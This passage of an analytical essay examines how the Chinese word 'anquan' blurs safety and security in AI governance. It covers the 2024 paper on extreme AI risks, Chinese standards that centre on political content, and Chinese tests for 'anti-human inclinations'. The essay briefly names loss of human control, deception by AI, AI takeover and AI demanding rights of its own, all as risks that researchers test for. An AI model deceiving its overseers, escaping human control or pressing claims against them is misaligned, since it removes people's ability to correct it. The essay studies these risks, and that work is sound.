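Seven months later, scientists from both sides wrote a longer text, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government, were among those who wrote it. Tsinghua published a Chinese translation, whose title also refers to "extreme risks" rather than anquan.

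Their summary lists three dangers: "large-scale social harms, malicious uses, and an irreversible loss of human control". The third is the most precise, since "irreversible" excludes ordinary malfunctions. "Social harms" is the easiest to misunderstand, because a Western reader may think of discrimination or lost jobs, while a Chinese official may also think of protests.

Scientists could agree on these texts, but governments have more to lose from a precise promise. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed a few days after the Oxford letter, was much vaguer.

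### Does the ambiguity help researchers or censors?

The favourable view is that the breadth of the word anquan protects Chinese researchers. Every ministry already supports work on anquan, so the term gives cover to research on rogue AI, which might otherwise look like an imported Western concern. In 2025 Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, published an article on "bottom-line" safety design. He warned of an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident and proposed safety thresholds, worst-case plans and backup systems. A national grant for research on China's national security law funded the article.

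Weng's article shows that a security budget can pay for work on accidents. It is weaker evidence that the word "anquan" made this possible, because he already studied national security policy, and a nuclear-scale accident would be a security problem in any language. CAICT's tests may be better evidence. Elmgren and Guest report that its testing platform checks models for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality", but also for "anti-human inclinations" and for AI that demands rights of its own. Researchers worried about an AI takeover can add such questions to a test the government already wants.

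Chinese leaders have also become more specific about the dangers of AI. In 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, spoke of "unprecedented risks" from AI and called for early warning and emergency response, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Contact with foreign scientists probably contributed to this change, and having one word for safety and security may have made that contact easier.

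China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives the sceptical view. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Singer thought the pledge strongly resembled Western thinking on catastrophic risk. But ten of the signatories also contributed to standards that require at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, on 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to the state.

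China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and praised the government's work instead, while the third recommended some but added government-sponsored ones. The test was small, with only a few questions, and the companies may also test for catastrophic risks. But the answers show that a model can respond this way and still count as "safe" under Chinese rules.

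The difference between guidance and binding rules supports the sceptics. Sheehan and Singer say that control of political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. Elmgren and Guest found that an early draft of the technical standard mentioned long-term risks, including biological weapons and deception by AI, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard did not. The risk of AI takeover has stayed in the voluntary framework, though Chinese guidance can turn into standards quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for new standards only four months after the first framework.

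The word anquan is probably not the main cause of this pattern. China's internet regulator oversees both TC260's AI framework and the rules on online speech, and it would want to censor chatbots whatever the subject was called. The shared word mainly makes the regulator's priorities harder for foreigners to see.

The word *anquan* can similarly hide military aims. Peng Cheng Lab, a state research institute, works on AI safety, and its director has warned about severe accidents. Elmgren and Guest still consider the lab a less suitable partner for foreign institutes because of its close links to the Chinese military. Methods developed in Shenzhen or California to make models more reliable can also make weapons more reliable. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) likewise found that Beijing's growing concern about AI safety remained tied to geopolitical competition.

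A foreign government that wants to cooperate on anquan can reduce the ambiguity by specifying a test in the agreement, such as whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Both sides could then compare methods without agreeing on what else the word covers. They would need much longer to agree on a test of whether a model respects "social stability".
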